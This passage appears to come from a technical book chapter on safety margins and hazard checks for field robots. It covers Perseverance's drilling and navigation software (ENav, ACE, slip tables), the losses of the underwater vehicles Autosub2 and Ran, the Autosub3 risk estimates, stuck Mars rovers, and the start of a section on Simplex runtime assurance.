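Wide margins also close safe routes and rule out good targets. Perseverance's team had to weigh this when it shortened the procedure for grinding a patch of rock. The rover used to spend the first of three planning cycles photographing candidate rocks with a camera on its arm. Those close-ups let the team allow for a sideways error of about 11 millimetres in where the drill would land. Without them, the three-sigma allowance was about 29 millimetres, and many small or rough rocks failed the checks because more of the surface around the target had to be suitable.

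The team kept a three-sigma margin, which covers 99.7 percent of placements, for checks that protect the hardware. For its other checks, it accepted 1.5 sigma, which covers 87 percent. This gave a margin of about 17 millimetres when predicting whether the instruments would fit.

With the smaller allowance and the Target Wizard software, the team could drop the cycle of close-ups. It never had to bring the cycle back in the next six abrasions, between sols 1151 and 1256, and the rover never stopped needlessly. The rover made the first of these abrasions, on a rock named Old Faithful Geyser, during a plan in which a software update already ruled out driving. The old procedure would have taken sols away from a drive campaign.

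Six successes are weak evidence about the new margin. If each attempt had an 87 percent chance of working, all six would work 43 percent of the time. But the change could save cycles overall even if some attempts fail. If a failed attempt wastes two cycles, a 13 percent chance of failure adds an average of 0.26 cycles per attempt, while skipping the close-ups saves one.

The same calculation gives a different result for hardware. Suppose that landing outside the allowance always broke a drill with 400 cycles of work left. At 1.5 sigma, the average loss would be 52 cycles per abrasion, and even at three sigma it would be 1.2. The true loss is lower, since a drill outside the allowance does damage only if the rock there is also the wrong shape, but the estimate shows why halving the three-sigma margin to save a day isn't worthwhile.

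### Losing Autosub2

No margin makes the chance of losing a robot under an ice shelf negligible, so someone has to decide how large a chance is acceptable.

The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton had no formal way of deciding this when it sent its autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) Autosub2 under Antarctica's Fimbulisen ice shelf. The vehicle had made more than 200 missions, but they averaged less than 10 kilometres each. On 16 February 2005 it became trapped beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the open sea (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007, *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*). A beacon gave the team its exact position, but nobody could reach it (National Oceanography Centre, *The Story of Autosub*).

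Fazackerley (2005), in *The ice pack may shut the door in our face*, reported that the £1.5 million Autosub2 had run into trouble and tried to float to the surface. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, was less certain and judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. The official inquiry could not examine the wreck, but it estimated a 52 percent chance that the underlying fault arose in manufacture or assembly, 25 percent in maintenance and 14 percent in design. Strutt also called the lack of formal risk assessment a major management weakness.

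### Estimating the risk under ice

The centre then developed a procedure for its next vehicle, Autosub3. The owner first sets the highest acceptable chance of loss, based on what the vehicle costs to buy, run and replace, how much use it has already had, and the owner's appetite for risk. The lead scientist lists the proposed missions and their distances under ice. Engineers then estimate the chance of losing the vehicle. If the estimate exceeds the owner's limit, they have to reduce the risk or drop missions.

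Autosub3 had been used too little under ice to estimate its risk of loss from past losses. The centre had a record of 67 faults from open-water trials, so it asked experts how likely each fault would have been to cause a loss elsewhere. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) gives the answers of eight experts from outside the centre. The table shows the lowest and highest individual averages and the mean across all eight experts.

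| Where the fault happens | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.2% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| Coastal water | 0.3% | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| Under sea ice | 1.7% | 28.2% | 11.3% |
| Under an ice shelf | 7.1% | 39.3% | 25.6% |

On average, the experts thought a fault was about 12 times as likely to cause the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf as in open water. They agreed much more on how to rank the dangers than on the probabilities. Brito and Griffiths divided them into optimists and pessimists and averaged each group separately, which kept both views in the model. Even the optimists considered some faults very dangerous. For one fault, in which a line had come loose, wrapped around the propulsion motor and jammed it, they put the chance of losing the vehicle under an ice shelf at 98 percent.

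To turn these answers into a chance of survival, the team adapted the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. Each fault multiplies the estimated chance of survival by

1 − p/n

where p is the chance that the fault causes a loss and n is the number of past missions that got at least that far. If 40 missions reached 5 kilometres and one then had a fault with p = 0.25, the factor is 0.994. If only 10 missions reached 100 kilometres and one then had a fault with p = 0.9, the factor is 0.91. A handful of long missions can therefore dominate the estimate for a long trip under ice.

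Autosub3 had a fault about every 33 kilometres. A cruder calculation, which assumes that faults come evenly, puts the chance of losing the vehicle on a 60-kilometre run under the shelf at 22 percent by the optimists' average and 42 percent by the pessimists'. Both figures are probably too high, because the trials had pushed the vehicle hard to expose its weaknesses.

The team could also lower the risk by having the vehicle travel some distance in open water before it went under the ice. Suppose the estimated chance of survival is 90 percent to 20 kilometres and 85 percent to 80 kilometres. A vehicle that has survived the first 20 kilometres then has a 94 percent chance (0.85/0.90) of surviving to 80 kilometres. Brito and Griffiths used their model to choose this monitoring distance for each mission.

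In January 2009 the centre took Autosub3 to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. The vehicle covered about 180 kilometres under the ice in three missions, then had a serious collision 55 kilometres into the fourth. The team recalculated the risk for the two remaining missions, and the owner judged it acceptable and approved them. Autosub3 came back, having travelled 510 kilometres under the shelf. Its return is only weak evidence that the risk estimate was right, because a vehicle with a 70 percent chance of survival would also usually come back.

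The judgements remain hard to check. Griffiths had made the earlier assessments alone while working closely with the Autosub team, and he and Trembanis acknowledged that this was open to criticism. Using more outside experts reduced that problem, but none of them had seen many vehicles lost under ice shelves. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) concede in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* that such assessments depend on subjective judgement as much as on hard statistics.

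### Losing Ran

In 2022 a seven-metre vehicle named Ran spent 27 days surveying beneath the Dotson ice shelf in West Antarctica and travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. The university, which owned Ran, took it back to Dotson in 2024. On the last planned mission of the cruise, Ran did not appear at the meeting point. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme the mission was part of, reported that searches by sonar, helicopter and drone found nothing.

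The collaboration dates the loss to the first weekend of February, but the university's announcement, *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024), appeared on 31 January, so the loss must have happened in January. Nobody has recovered Ran, and none of these accounts gives a cause. The team had built up its missions in stages, starting outside the ice and near the sea floor before surveying the underside of the shelf. Anna Wåhlin, who led the expedition, said that "we knew that something like this could happen". According to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, insurance and a donation are paying for a successor with better navigation and decision support for emergencies, due in the winter of 2026/2027.

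A team that keeps accepting a small risk should expect to lose a vehicle eventually. If each mission has a 2 percent chance of loss, the chance of surviving 20 missions is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. By the 35th mission, the team is more likely than not to have lost the vehicle. The team also cannot confirm the 2 percent figure from its own record, because 20 missions without a loss show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below about 14 percent per mission.

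The order of missions matters because a lost vehicle can't do the ones that remain. Suppose a cruise has four missions with a 2 percent chance of loss each and one with a 20 percent chance. The team can expect to complete 3.8 missions if the dangerous one goes first and 4.5 if it goes last. Ran was lost at the end of its cruise, so the team lost the vehicle and the data from that dive but kept the work it had already done.

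### Many cheap robots

In *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, Rodney Brooks and Anita Flynn (1989) of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory argued that sending one large, expensive rover on a space mission makes planners so cautious that they avoid loose slopes and rough ground, even where the science is most interesting. They proposed sending many robots of one or two kilograms each, which mass production would make cheap enough for planners to accept that some would fail.

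Brooks and Flynn's robot Genghis had six legs, weighed about a kilogram and took 12 weeks to build. It didn't plan where to put its feet. Simple reactions corrected its movement when a leg hit an obstacle or its body pitched. Brooks and Flynn also thought that small robots would be damaged less when they fell, and that operating without control from Earth would make them simpler and therefore more reliable.

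Using several robots can make up for the low reliability of each one. If ten robots each have an independent 50 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9 percent. Ocean researchers have had some success with a similar approach. Griffiths and Trembanis report that eight of the first ten Seagliders, which are small underwater gliders, were lost, but only two of the next twelve had been lost by September 2005. Lessons from the early losses may partly explain the improvement, though the gliders also worked in waters that varied greatly in difficulty.

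One objection is that identical robots can share a fatal weakness. If there is a 20 percent chance that a software error or a dust storm destroys all ten robots in a fleet, the chance that at least one survives drops to 80 percent, and adding more copies barely helps. Using cheaper robots also doesn't recover lost data. A £1.5 million vehicle with a 2 percent chance of loss and a £150,000 vehicle with a 20 percent chance both cost an average of £30,000 in hardware per mission, but the cheaper one fails to return from one mission in five.

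Small robots also can't do some of the work. A 1.5-kilogram robot weighs less than 6 newtons on Mars, so unless it was anchored, it would push itself off the ground long before it reached the 350 newtons that Perseverance uses to grind a rock. Brooks and Flynn expected scientists to redesign their instruments for smaller robots, which works better for a camera or a simple chemical sensor than for a coring drill.

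One proposed compromise is for a large rover to carry a few small robots and send them to places too risky for itself. Perseverance took a 1.8-kilogram helicopter named Ingenuity to Mars, and NASA planned up to five test flights. Ingenuity made 72, many of them to scout ahead of the rover. Damage to its rotor blades ended its flights in January 2024, but the rover continued its mission.

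## Judging the terrain before moving

Hazard analysis gives engineers limits for tilt, slip and clearance, but the robot has to apply them to ground it first sees on arrival. It does this with a predictive check, which tests a planned motion against a terrain model before the motion starts. On the Perseverance rover, this check is part of ENav (Enhanced Navigation), the software behind the AutoNav function.

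### From photographs to a metre of driving

During an AutoNav drive, Perseverance repeats five steps about once per metre.

1. The navigation cameras on the mast take a stereo pair, and the vision computer works out the distance to hundreds of thousands of points.
2. Software sorts the points into a grid and averages the heights in each cell, which gives a height map of the ground around the rover.
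3. ENav lays a branching set of candidate paths over the map and ranks them by how well each would bring the rover towards its next waypoint.
4. Starting at the top of the list, it tests the paths for safety with an algorithm named Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE).
5. The rover drives a short distance along the best path that passes, and the cycle begins again.

According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, ENav looks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead. The rover therefore examines most patches of ground several times, from closer each time, before a wheel reaches them. It replanned its route this way on 15 July 2023 to avoid a 35-centimetre rock, as JPL's *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023) shows in a playback of the rover's data.

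ENav ranks the paths before testing them because ranking takes much less computation. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations with paths of five 1.5-metre segments and a safety test every 25 centimetres, or 30 tests per path. One test takes 10 to 15 milliseconds on Perseverance's type of processor, so a whole path takes 0.3 to 0.45 seconds. In the 24 seconds it takes to drive a metre at top speed, the rover could test between 53 and 80 paths if the processor had nothing else to do. Testing a thousand paths separately would take at least five minutes.

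*MLNav* (2022) describes two drawbacks of this shortcut. If the only safe path is at the bottom of the list, ENav has to test every path above it first. And if the best safe path is below the point where ENav stops testing, the rover takes a worse one. Researchers have tried to improve the ranking with machine learning without changing the safety test.

ENav also rejects any path that would put a wheel on ground with no height data. Stereo vision can leave gaps in the map where sand has too little texture to match between two images, or where a ripple hides the ground behind it. These gaps influenced the route of the rapid traverse in 2022. The straight line to the delta was 2.4 kilometres long but crossed Séítah, a region of sand ripples and rocky outcrops. Rankin and colleagues expected the rover to cover less than 50 metres on many sols there, compared with 200 to 250 metres per sol on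 a 4.8-kilometre route around it. The long route took 24 sols of driving, while the short one would have taken 48 at 50 metres per sol.

### Enlarging every rock

Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity used an earlier program, GESTALT (Grid-based Estimation of Surface Traversability Applied to Local Terrain). GESTALT also starts from a height map and fits a plane to each rover-sized patch of ground. It then gives the patch a "goodness" score based on factors such as how far the ground departs from the plane and how high the steps are between neighbouring cells.

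GESTALT then treats the rover as a single point and enlarges each obstacle by the rover's radius. If the point stays outside the enlarged area, no part of the rover can touch the obstacle. The method needs little computation and works whichever way the rover faces, but it rules out some gaps that the rover could fit through. Curiosity is less than 3 metres wide, but its software keeps a safety bubble about 5 metres wide around it, so two boulders 4.5 metres apart block its way.

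If the radius is 2.5 metres, a rock 30 centimetres across blocks a circle of about 22 square metres. Fifty-four such rocks, with no overlap between their circles, would block an area equal to a field of 30 by 40 metres, although the rocks would cover only 0.3 percent of it. Under GESTALT, the rover also can't straddle a rock, even one low enough to pass well beneath it.

Otsu and colleagues report that GESTALT often failed to find a path once rocks covered 10 percent of the ground, and that surveys from orbit put parts of Jezero Crater, Perseverance's destination, at 15 to 20 percent. Engineers couldn't simply relax GESTALT's scoring, because they had tuned it to be safe on the roughest ground, where fitting a plane underestimates the danger. The same settings made it too strict on the nearly flat ground where rovers do most of their driving.

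### Following the ground up through the suspension

ACE evaluates the wheels one at a time. Perseverance has three on each side. A beam called the bogie carries the middle and rear wheels. The bogie pivots on a larger beam, the rocker, which carries the front wheel. A mechanism across the body links the two rockers, so when one tips up relative to the body, the other tips down by the same angle.

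Someone who knew the exact height of all six wheels could calculate the tilt of the body and the height of its belly. In practice nobody knows exactly where each wheel will touch, and finding out by simulation takes repeated trial calculations that are too slow for the rover's computer. ACE instead calculates how bad the result could be:

1. For a planned position and heading, draw a rectangle around each wheel, large enough to contain every place where that wheel might touch the ground.
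2. Find the lowest and highest ground in each rectangle.
3. Carry these two heights through the geometry of the suspension to get a range for every joint and for the body.
4. Reject the position if the worst value in any range breaks a limit.

The formulas below come from Otsu and colleagues, in simpler notation. F, M and R are the heights of the front, middle and rear wheels on one side. Heights are measured downwards, so a larger number means a lower wheel.

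| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Angle of the bogie | β = a + arcsin((M − R)/s) |
| Height of the bogie pivot | B = M − p sin β |
| Angle of the rocker | ρ = a′ + arcsin((F − B)/s′) |
| Height of the rocker pivot | D = F − p′ sin ρ |
| Roll of the body | φ = arcsin((D₂ − D₁)/w) |
| Pitch of the body | θ = ρ₀ − (ρ₁ + ρ₂)/2 |
| Change in rocker angle | (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/2 |
| Change in bogie angle | (ρ − ρ₀) − (β − β₀) |
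| Height of the body | H = (D₁ + D₂)/2 + x sin θ cos φ + h cos θ cos φ |

The lengths and angles of the beams are fixed. The line from the middle wheel to the rear wheel has length s, the line from the middle wheel to the bogie pivot has length p, and the angle between them is a. Primed letters are the corresponding quantities in the triangle formed by the front wheel, the bogie pivot and the rocker pivot. Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the left and right sides, and 0 marks the value on flat ground. The rocker pivots are w apart, and each is x ahead of and h above the body's reference point, which is at ground level when the rover is on flat ground.

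ACE puts ranges into these formulas instead of single numbers. When it subtracts one range from another, it pairs the extremes that give the widest result:

[x⁻, x⁺] − [y⁻, y⁺] = [x⁻ − y⁺, x⁺ − y⁻]

Suppose the left rocker pivot could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90 metres below a fixed level, and the right one from 0.85 to 0.95 metres. The difference in height is then between −0.05 and 0.15 metres. If the pivots are 1.5 metres apart, the roll is between −1.9 and 5.7 degrees, and ACE compares 5.7 degrees with the limit.

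Three wheels with two extremes each give eight combinations per side. ACE doesn't need to search through them. A joint always drops when one of its wheels drops, so engineers can work out in advance which combination is worst for each quantity.

The last calculation is the clearance under the belly. If the belly is L long and W wide, and hangs c above the ground on a flat surface, its lowest corner is at

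P = H − c cos θ cos φ + (L/2) sin θ cos φ + (W/2) sin φ

The clearance is G − P, where G is the height of the highest ground under the belly. ACE takes the worst value of each term separately, even if no single rover position could produce them all at once. It then applies limits to the clearance, the tilt, the suspension angles and the "wheel drop", the difference between the highest and lowest ground a wheel might rest on.

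A simplified, illustrative example leaves out the tilt. Suppose the belly is 0.60 metres above the bottoms of the wheels, the wheels might rest 0.10 metres lower than expected, and a rock under the belly is 0.28 metres high. The worst clearance is

0.60 − 0.10 − 0.28 = 0.22 metres

This clearance fails the 0.25-metre limit that Perseverance used before a change in 2024, but passes the 0.20-metre limit it used afterwards. A roll of 5.7 degrees would lower one edge of a belly 1.2 metres wide by about 6 centimetres. If the rock were under that edge, the clearance would be roughly 0.16 metres, which fails both limits.

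### When the bounds hold

ACE's bounds are guaranteed only under three conditions. Each wheel's rectangle must contain every point the wheel could touch, including points it might reach by slipping or sinking. The real ground must lie between the highest and lowest heights on the map. The suspension must also stay in the range where lowering a wheel lowers the joint above it. That relationship would no longer hold if a rear link swung to vertical, but Perseverance's mechanical stops prevent this.

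In simulations where ACE received a perfect height map, the true tilt and clearance always stayed within ACE's bounds. The results were different on real ground. Otsu and colleagues drove a test rover named Athena for 130 metres on slopes of 6 to 12 degrees in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor test area, and compared ACE's bounds with the rover's measured position. They then widened every height range by a few millimetres in each direction and repeated the calculation.

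| Allowance for height error | Samples within the bounds | Largest miss in roll | Largest miss in pitch | Largest miss in clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 2.6° | 3.2° | 12 mm |
| 5 mm | 99.70% | 1.7° | 2.0° | 0 |
| 10 mm | 99.95% | 0.7° | 0.9° | 0 |
| 15 mm | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose the 15 millimetres using the same 130 metres of driving that produced the score. Different soil, different light or a camera fault could produce larger errors.

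A second test rover, Scarecrow, has nearly the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance. It spent 42 days in the Mars Yard on some of the hardest ground the team expected at the landing site, and by the end it could drive more than 40 metres through dense rocks. Its suspension angles also occasionally went outside ACE's bounds. To find out why, the team ran ACE in simulation on a true height map and saw no violations. When they added simulated camera errors, they saw about as many violations as on the real rover. The suspension formulas were therefore sound, and most of the violations came from errors in the map.

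Some of the map's errors come from averaging the heights within each grid cell. If a narrow spike of rock 28 centimetres high fills half of a cell and level ground fills the rest, the average height is 14 centimetres, which is 14 centimetres too low for the rock. Few rocks have that shape, but an allowance of 15 millimetres would not cover the error for one that did.

### What the caution costs

ACE rejects some safe positions. In one simulated drive, it warned that the rover might pitch by 10 degrees when the true pitch was about 1 degree, because a large rock lay inside a wheel's rectangle but the wheel missed it. Otsu and colleagues accept these false alarms because each one means some lost driving, while a missed hazard could end the mission.

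To measure the drawback, the researchers generated 80 flat fields with random rocks and drove a simulated Curiosity-sized rover 20 metres across each. They compared ACE with a program modelled on GESTALT and with an ideal check that used the rover's exact position on the ground but would be too slow for a real rover.

| Ground covered by rocks | GESTALT type: success | ACE: success | GESTALT type: extra distance | ACE: extra distance | Ideal check: extra distance |
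|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | At least 95% | 33% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 15% | 0% | At least 95% | No successful runs | 12% | Almost none |
| 20% | 0% | Much lower | No successful runs | 33% | 3% |

The ideal check succeeded in every field, so a safe route existed whenever ACE failed to find one. Each level had only 20 fields, and 19 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 75 percent, but the difference between zero and 95 percent is far too large to be chance. The team could not use the flight version of GESTALT for technical and security reasons, so the rival program was a reconstruction.

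ACE is also fast. On a small commercial computer it took 11 microseconds per position, while fitting a plane to about 100 points took 26. Its run time is the same on rough ground as on smooth, so engineers can count on each test finishing in time. Earlier rovers, which also processed images more slowly, stopped for about two minutes at each step of autonomous driving. Perseverance usually stops only to steer its wheels.

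On Mars, the false alarms became a serious problem in March 2024, when Perseverance entered terrain where AutoNav couldn't find a route. Verma and colleagues report that the 35 drives people planned there averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for AutoNav drives over the whole mission. People could find safe paths, but only as far ahead as they could see in the latest photographs.

### Allowing for slip

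The rectangles around the wheels, which the operators call wheelboxes, have to cover every place the wheels could end up after a short drive, nominally one metre. On firm, level ground the boxes can be small. On a slope they have to be larger, because the wheels slip and the rover may stop well short of its target.

ENav predicts slip with a table that lists the expected slip at each tilt. Engineers build the table by sorting slip measurements from Curiosity, Perseverance and test rovers into 2-degree bands of tilt. For each band, they pick a slip value that is at or above a chosen share of the measurements. For example, if that share were 90 percent, and 90 percent of the drives at 18 to 20 degrees had slipped by less than 40 percent, the table would list 40 percent for that band. Choosing a larger share makes the table more cautious because it predicts more slip.

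Suppose the rover plans to move one metre. If it might slip by up to 20 percent, each wheel could stop anywhere in the last 0.2 metres of the path. If it might slip by up to 60 percent, that stretch grows to 0.6 metres, and the wheelbox is more likely to contain a rock or a hole. On a slope, the longer wheelbox also covers a greater range of heights, even if the ground is smooth. A 20-degree slope rises 7 centimetres over 0.2 metres and 22 centimetres over 0.6 metres. The predicted wheel drop therefore increases, and the worst-case belly clearance decreases. According to Verma and colleagues, the limits on wheel drop and belly clearance are among the most common reasons ENav finds no path.

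Perseverance used a single slip table for its first three and a half years. On firm slopes the table predicted too much slip and blocked safe routes. On loose slopes it predicted too little, so the wheelboxes may have been too small. In October 2024 the team began keeping several tables on board and choosing one for each region, based on how much the rover had slipped since entering it. With a matching table, operators could also let AutoNav continue at up to 80 percent slip, up from the previous limit of 60 percent.

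The rover first used the new tables on Summerland Trail, but they did not improve its wheels' grip on the loose soil. According to Maimone and colleagues, a change of route got the rover up the hill. Planners noticed rocks poking through the soil on the northern side and guessed that the ground there would be less slippery. The rover reached it by driving across the slope, backwards, or both.

A slip table's main weakness is that it predicts slip from tilt alone. It gives a 20-degree slope the same value whether the ground is bedrock or sand, unless someone chooses a different table. Choosing one takes measurements from the new ground, so the rover has to drive onto a doubtful slope before anyone knows which table fits it.

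### Losing the corridor

The height map moves with the rover, so it shows accurately where nearby rocks are relative to the wheels, even after a long drive. Position errors do affect the keep-out zones, because people drew those on an orbital map, so ENav enlarges the zones as the errors build up.

Even a small error in heading can put a rover metres off course. Perseverance tracks its heading with gyroscopes, which drift. If the heading is wrong by an angle e, the rover is off to one side by D sin e after driving a distance D. An error of 1 degree puts it 2.1 metres off after 120 metres and 8.2 metres off after 470. On long drives, Perseverance can stop about every 120 metres to photograph the Sun and correct its heading. This slows the growth of the sideways error but doesn't remove what has already built up.

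The drive stopped on sol 385 because the enlarged zones closed the corridor between two craters, not because of the terrain itself. The rover drove 245 metres the next sol, after people had reset the error.

Engineers could have delayed that stop by assuming that position errors grow more slowly. If that assumption were wrong, the rover could drive into a crater while its map showed it outside the zone. Correcting the position from photographs reopens the corridor without reducing the safety margin.

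### Sand that looks like ground

Two of the earlier rovers would have got stuck even with a perfect height map, a suitable slip table and an exact position. On 26 April 2005, its 446th sol, Opportunity was crossing a plain of low sand ripples, as it had done for weeks. It drove onto one about 30 centimetres high, which the team named Purgatory, and stopped making progress while its wheels kept turning. All four corner wheels dug in by more than their radius.

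A geometric check would have found nothing wrong, because the ripple was low and smooth and resembled many that the rover had already crossed. Visual odometry could have revealed the slip, but it took so much computing time that operators didn't run it throughout long drives. Instead, the rover estimated its progress from how far its wheels had turned.

Engineers rehearsed the escape with a test rover in a sandbox at JPL, and Opportunity came free on 4 June, after more than five weeks. Operators then added slip checks to long drives. At set intervals, the rover used visual odometry to compare how far it had moved with how far its wheels had turned, and it stopped if the difference was too large. Operators had not found a way to recognise a soft ripple in advance, so they used these checks to limit how deep the rover could dig before it stopped.

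In the spring of 2009, Spirit was driving past a low plateau named Home Plate, dragging a front wheel that had failed three years earlier. Its cameras had shown only the top of a thin crust, and the wheels broke through into loose, sulphate-rich sand. By early May they had sunk about halfway in.

The team tested escape manoeuvres on Earth for months before Spirit tried to move again in November. A second wheel then failed. In January 2010 NASA announced that Spirit would work as a stationary laboratory. The rover was tilted at a poor angle for collecting winter sunlight, and it sent its last message that March.

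A slip check could have helped more at Purgatory than at Home Plate. At Purgatory, the rover would probably have stopped after a few metres of useless wheel turns, with its wheels less deeply buried. At Home Plate, the crust gave way under a rover that had already lost the use of a wheel, and the rover was in the sand by the time slip was measurable.

Perseverance now runs visual odometry for more than 99 percent of its driving, according to Maimone and colleagues, but its planners don't mark every patch of sand as a keep-out zone. During the rapid traverse in 2022, the team let AutoNav drive through small ripples for the first time, and the wheels hardly slipped. If the planners had ruled out every ripple because of Purgatory, they would have lost direct routes that proved safe. Those crossings are little evidence that the next field of ripples will be safe, however, since Opportunity also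 had a good record on ripples until it got stuck at Purgatory on sol 446.

### Rocks too small to avoid

Curiosity's wheels are half a metre across, with an aluminium skin only 0.75 millimetres thick between the treads. In 2013, little more than a year after the rover landed, photographs showed holes and tears in the skin growing faster than the team had expected. The rover had been crossing ground studded with small, sharp rocks cemented in place. These rocks did not roll away or sink under a wheel as loose stones do, and the other wheels pushed the front and middle wheels against the sharp points.

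The Robot Report quotes the JPL engineer Jennifer Trosper as saying that "our AutoNav didn't avoid those". GESTALT didn't avoid them because it checked for steps and slopes that could stop the rover or tip it over, and a rock a few centimetres high does neither. The damage also built up over thousands of small impacts, so a check that assesses each stretch of ground separately can pass every stretch while the wheels wear out.

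The team responded by photographing the wheels regularly, choosing routes over softer or smoother ground, and sometimes driving backwards to take load off the front wheels. In 2017 it added software that adjusts each wheel's speed to the shape of the ground, so the wheels push less hard against one another.

Curiosity also relied less on autonomous driving, because people could look for sharp rocks in photographs and the software couldn't. Rankin and colleagues count 1,117 metres of AutoNav driving by April 2022, so Trosper's claim that Curiosity "couldn't AutoNav" because of the wear is a little too strong. But Perseverance drove more than four times as far under AutoNav in one month. Rankin and colleagues name the need to stop for samples as another reason for Curiosity's low total.

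Engineers made Perseverance's wheels slightly larger and narrower than Curiosity's, with a thicker skin and 48 gently curved treads instead of 24 zigzag ones. ENav still uses the shape of the ground to assess it, and a height map with 10-centimetre cells can't distinguish a sharp point from a rounded one, so protection against sharp rocks depends on the metal in the wheels and the people who choose the route.

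## Stopping unsafe actions while the robot moves

A check made before a drive can miss soft sand, a sharp rock or a mistake in the height map. Field robots therefore have further checks that limit each motion or stop it partway.

### Three layers on Spirit and Opportunity

The driving software on Spirit and Opportunity had three layers of safety checks, according to Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers*.

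Command limits applied on all terrain. Each drive command had a maximum duration, and all driving had to end by a set time of day. Software also limited repetitive manoeuvres, so a rover blocked by a rock could not keep backing up and trying again indefinitely. Other limits prevented a drive from starting while another activity was using equipment the drive needed, such as the mast cameras.

GESTALT made the predictive checks by testing for steps, slopes and rough ground. While the rover moved, software made the reactive checks by comparing motor currents, tilt and suspension angles with fixed limits. It halted the rover when a measurement passed its limit.

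These layers use different information, so one can work when another fails. Suppose a rover drives towards a smooth slope of loose sand. The predictive check allows the drive because the slope's shape is harmless. When the wheels start to spin, a slip check can stop the rover, but only if visual odometry is working. If it isn't, the time limit still ends the attempt, since it needs only a clock. The two rovers had a top speed of 5 centimetres per second, so with a 60-second limit the wheels could drive a rover at most 3 metres.

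Reactive checks could stop a rover that was already in a risky situation. The engineers added predictive checks because a rover that kept driving into such situations and stopping would not get far.

### Goal errors and motion errors

When a drive ended early, the software also recorded whether the rover could safely move again. *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) lists ten goal errors and ten motion errors. After a goal error, the rover was still safe but had not done what it was told. A motion error meant that the rover was in an unexpected state, and the software blocked all further motion until people on Earth had examined the data.

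Some of the faults sound alike but fall into different classes:

| Goal error | Motion error |
|---|---|
| The drive to a waypoint runs out of time | A single step of that drive runs out of time |
| The software can't find a safe path | The rover's tilt is too great or unknown |
| Visual odometry fails too many times | The unit that measures tilt and rotation has a problem |
| The time-of-day limit arrives | The arm leaves its stowed position during the drive |

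If a single step takes too long, the wheels are probably not moving as commanded, because a step is short and its duration is predictable. A drive to a waypoint, however, can run out of time just because the rover had to go around a lot of rocks.

The software also treated an unknown tilt as seriously as an excessive one. If it had treated a missing reading as safe, a broken sensor would have disabled the check without anyone noticing.

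The classification is imperfect because it treats getting stuck as a goal error, like any other case of too little progress. A stuck rover may be in no immediate danger, but it can dig itself in deeper if a later command turns the wheels. Planners therefore have to allow for this when they write the commands that follow a drive.

### Perseverance's tilt check

Perseverance's software checks the rover's tilt eight times per second during a drive and stops the drive if the tilt exceeds 25 degrees. Verma and colleagues explain that this limit is separate from the one AutoNav uses to plan a path. In 2024 the team raised the planning limit from 16 degrees to 20 and then to 24, but left the stopping limit at 25.

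The two checks also use different sensors. AutoNav predicts tilt from a map made with stereo photographs, while the reactive check measures it with accelerometers, which sense the direction of gravity. A mistake in the map can send the rover onto a slope that is too steep, but it can't make the accelerometer reading wrong.

Raising the planning limit reduced the gap between the planning and reactive limits from 9 degrees to 1. A small map error can now cause a path that passes the planning check to trigger the reactive check. However, the later stops on the way to the crater rim were triggered by slip, not tilt.

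The check cannot prevent every tilt above 25 degrees, because it acts only after a measurement has passed the limit. On sol 700 Perseverance reached 25.4 degrees, its highest tilt until then. A 0.4-degree overshoot matters little if the rover would tip over only at a much steeper angle. Spirit and Opportunity, which had a similar suspension, were stable up to 45 degrees when standing still, and their drivers needed special approval to go above 25.

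A rover can lose its grip on slopes much gentler than those that would tip it over. Opportunity's wheels slipped completely on a soil slope of only 17 degrees when it first tried to leave the crater it had landed in. A tilt check protects against tipping over, so the rover also needs a slip check to avoid getting stuck.

### Why slow robots are easier to stop

If a robot moves at speed v, its software checks for danger every T seconds, and its brakes slow it at a rate a, it can travel up to

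vT + v²/2a

between the moment a hazard becomes detectable and the moment it stops. The first term is the distance it covers before the next check, and the second is its braking distance.

A rover driving at 120 metres per hour, a little below Perseverance's top speed, covers about 4 millimetres between checks made eight times per second. A vehicle moving at 5 metres per second covers about 0.6 metres in the same interval. If it then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 4.2 metres to stop, or 4.8 metres in all. The vehicle is 150 times as fast as the rover, but at the same deceleration it needs about 1,100 times the total distance to stop, including the distance travelled between checks.

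Driving slowly is therefore itself a safety measure. In 4 millimetres of driving, a rover whose wheels are 2 metres apart can change its tilt by only about a tenth of a degree, even if one wheel climbs a vertical face. Software that checks the tilt eight times per second will detect the change long before the rover tips.

That calculation assumes the wheels control the rover's motion. If the ground gives way and the rover slides, it can move much further between checks, and stopping the wheels may not stop the slide.

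### Handing control to a simpler system

The rovers can respond to most failed checks by stopping. A robot that is moving too fast to stop at once, or that isn't safe when stopped, needs a more careful response. For these robots, engineers use runtime assurance, which monitors the main controller as it runs and switches to a verified fallback before the robot exceeds a safety limit.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without endangering the machine it ran. It has three parts:

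1. A complex controller does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is always safe.
2. A fallback controller does less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe from a known set of starting conditions.
3. A monitor decides which of the two is in control.

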